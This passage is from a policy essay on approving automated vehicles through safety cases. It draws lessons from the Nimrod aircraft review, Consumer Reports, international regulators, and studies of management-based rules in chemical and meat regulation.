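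A regulator can rely on a safety case and still require tests, as the European Union already does in its approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The rules contain performance requirements and tests. According to the text on EUR-Lex, these systems are so complex that makers must supplement the tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

### Arguments written to persuade

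The people who write a safety case usually want approval, and may collect evidence for their claim without looking hard for evidence against it. A well-known example is the safety case that BAE Systems completed in 2005 for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after air-to-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the loss of a Nimrod aircraft, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented it. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and preparing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, should not have supported the work.

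Consumer Reports similarly fears that safety cases for cars in the United States could become a "documentation exercise" if the maker alone judged them, so it asks for independent assessment by NHTSA or outside experts. The *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), from the Center for Auto Safety, an American campaign group, includes an item on whether the applicant has passed an audit by competent, independent auditors. These are good remedies, but independence alone is not enough, since the Nimrod had an independent adviser too. An auditor must also be able to understand the evidence, have time to read it, and lose nothing by objecting.

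A regulator could also require every safety case to state which observations would show that it is wrong. In the Austin example, the operator would promise beforehand to withdraw its claim if more than 1% of the assistants' answers were wrong. Monitoring would then test the argument even if the people who wrote it were biased. The Nimrod's long flying record misled people partly because nobody asked whether that record would have revealed the particular fire risk.

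### Expertise and a clear line to meet

An official who judges a safety case, unlike a brake inspector, has to understand simulation, statistics and the driving system well enough to notice what is missing, and the maker's engineers will nearly always know more. Countries recognise one another's approvals under the 1958 agreement, so a maker could look for the least demanding authority, and an approval given there by mistake would carry over to other countries.

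Japan has drawn attention to driving systems that use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions. Engineers can't easily explain such a model's actions, reproduce them or find the root cause of a crash. Another guidance proposal would require a root cause analysis of any collision during road tests by the maker or the authority, and evidence that the maker has dealt with any cause involving the system. A company using a single model might be able to show only that retraining stopped the failure in the tested situation.

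Authorities can reduce the gap in expertise by sharing what they learn. A workshop on implementing the two rules met for the first time on 15 October 2026 to exchange information and interpretations. The Netherlands has proposed extending management audits to the data, development, validation and monitoring of AI. This would avoid the need to write a new test for each product. The proposal would give auditors specific things to inspect, but they would still need to be able to judge whether what they found was good.

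Makers also lose a clear target. An engineer who has to make a car stop within 70 metres knows when the work is finished, but one who has to remove unreasonable risk may learn only at the end that the authority wanted more. A careful company may spend more than it needs to, while a careless one may argue that its weak evidence is enough. Consumer Reports makes the same complaint on the public's behalf, calling the comparison with human drivers "by itself insufficient" without objective criteria that a maker can certify against and NHTSA can enforce.

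Carmakers have objected less than this argument would suggest, and their international association welcomed the texts. Large companies may value the freedom to justify different designs, and they have the staff to write long arguments. A newcomer with a good system but a small legal department could find writing them harder. Less predictable tests also have some advantage. Volkswagen's engineers could write software to pass an emissions test because they knew exactly what the tester would do. It is much harder to prepare in this way for an assessor who chooses some scenarios after reading the safety case.

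Regulators could restore some of the clear line between passing and failing by setting minimum results for narrow functions, such as avoiding a mannequin, and using safety cases for everything else. China and the European Union already combine the two. Consumer Reports likewise insists that submitting a safety case should not exempt a maker from federal safety standards.

### Evidence from other management-based rules

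An audit can confirm that a company holds safety meetings, trains its staff and records hazards while its cars still drive badly. Evidence is therefore needed to determine whether management-based rules improve results, and other industries have some experience with such rules.

In the 1990s several American states required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plans. In 2007 the economist Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws. Plants that had to plan reduced their reported releases more than the others, which is surprisingly good evidence for a rule that requires only a procedure. The improvement seemed to fade after about six years. Because the companies reported their own releases, some of the improvement may also reflect changes in reporting rather than lower releases.

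Planning may work because it makes managers notice cheap improvements, which would also explain why the effect fades once they have made them. A factory can save money by wasting less of a chemical, but a robotaxi company may lose time and passengers if its cars drive more cautiously around school buses. Its managers therefore have less reason to act if they find a hazard there, unless someone outside the company is watching the results.

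American meat inspection combined required procedures with limits on test results. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required each plant to identify the points at which contamination could occur, control them and keep records. It also set limits for salmonella. In a set of 51 chicken carcasses, for example, no more than 12 could test positive. The share of positive tests on chickens fell from about 20% before the rule to about 10% in 2000, then rose to about 16% by 2005. Nobody can say how much of the fall came from the procedures and how much from the limits, because plants had to meet both requirements.

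The limits also led to a legal dispute when the department tried to withdraw its inspectors from Supreme Beef, a Texas meat-grinding company that had failed the salmonella tests three times. Withdrawing them would have closed the plant. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department could not use the limit this way. The law let it act against insanitary conditions inside a plant, but the salmonella could have arrived in the meat that Supreme Beef bought. A vehicle authority could face the same dispute if it suspended an approval over a high crash rate and the maker blamed other drivers. It would therefore need legal power to act on monitoring results as well as on faults in the maker's procedures.
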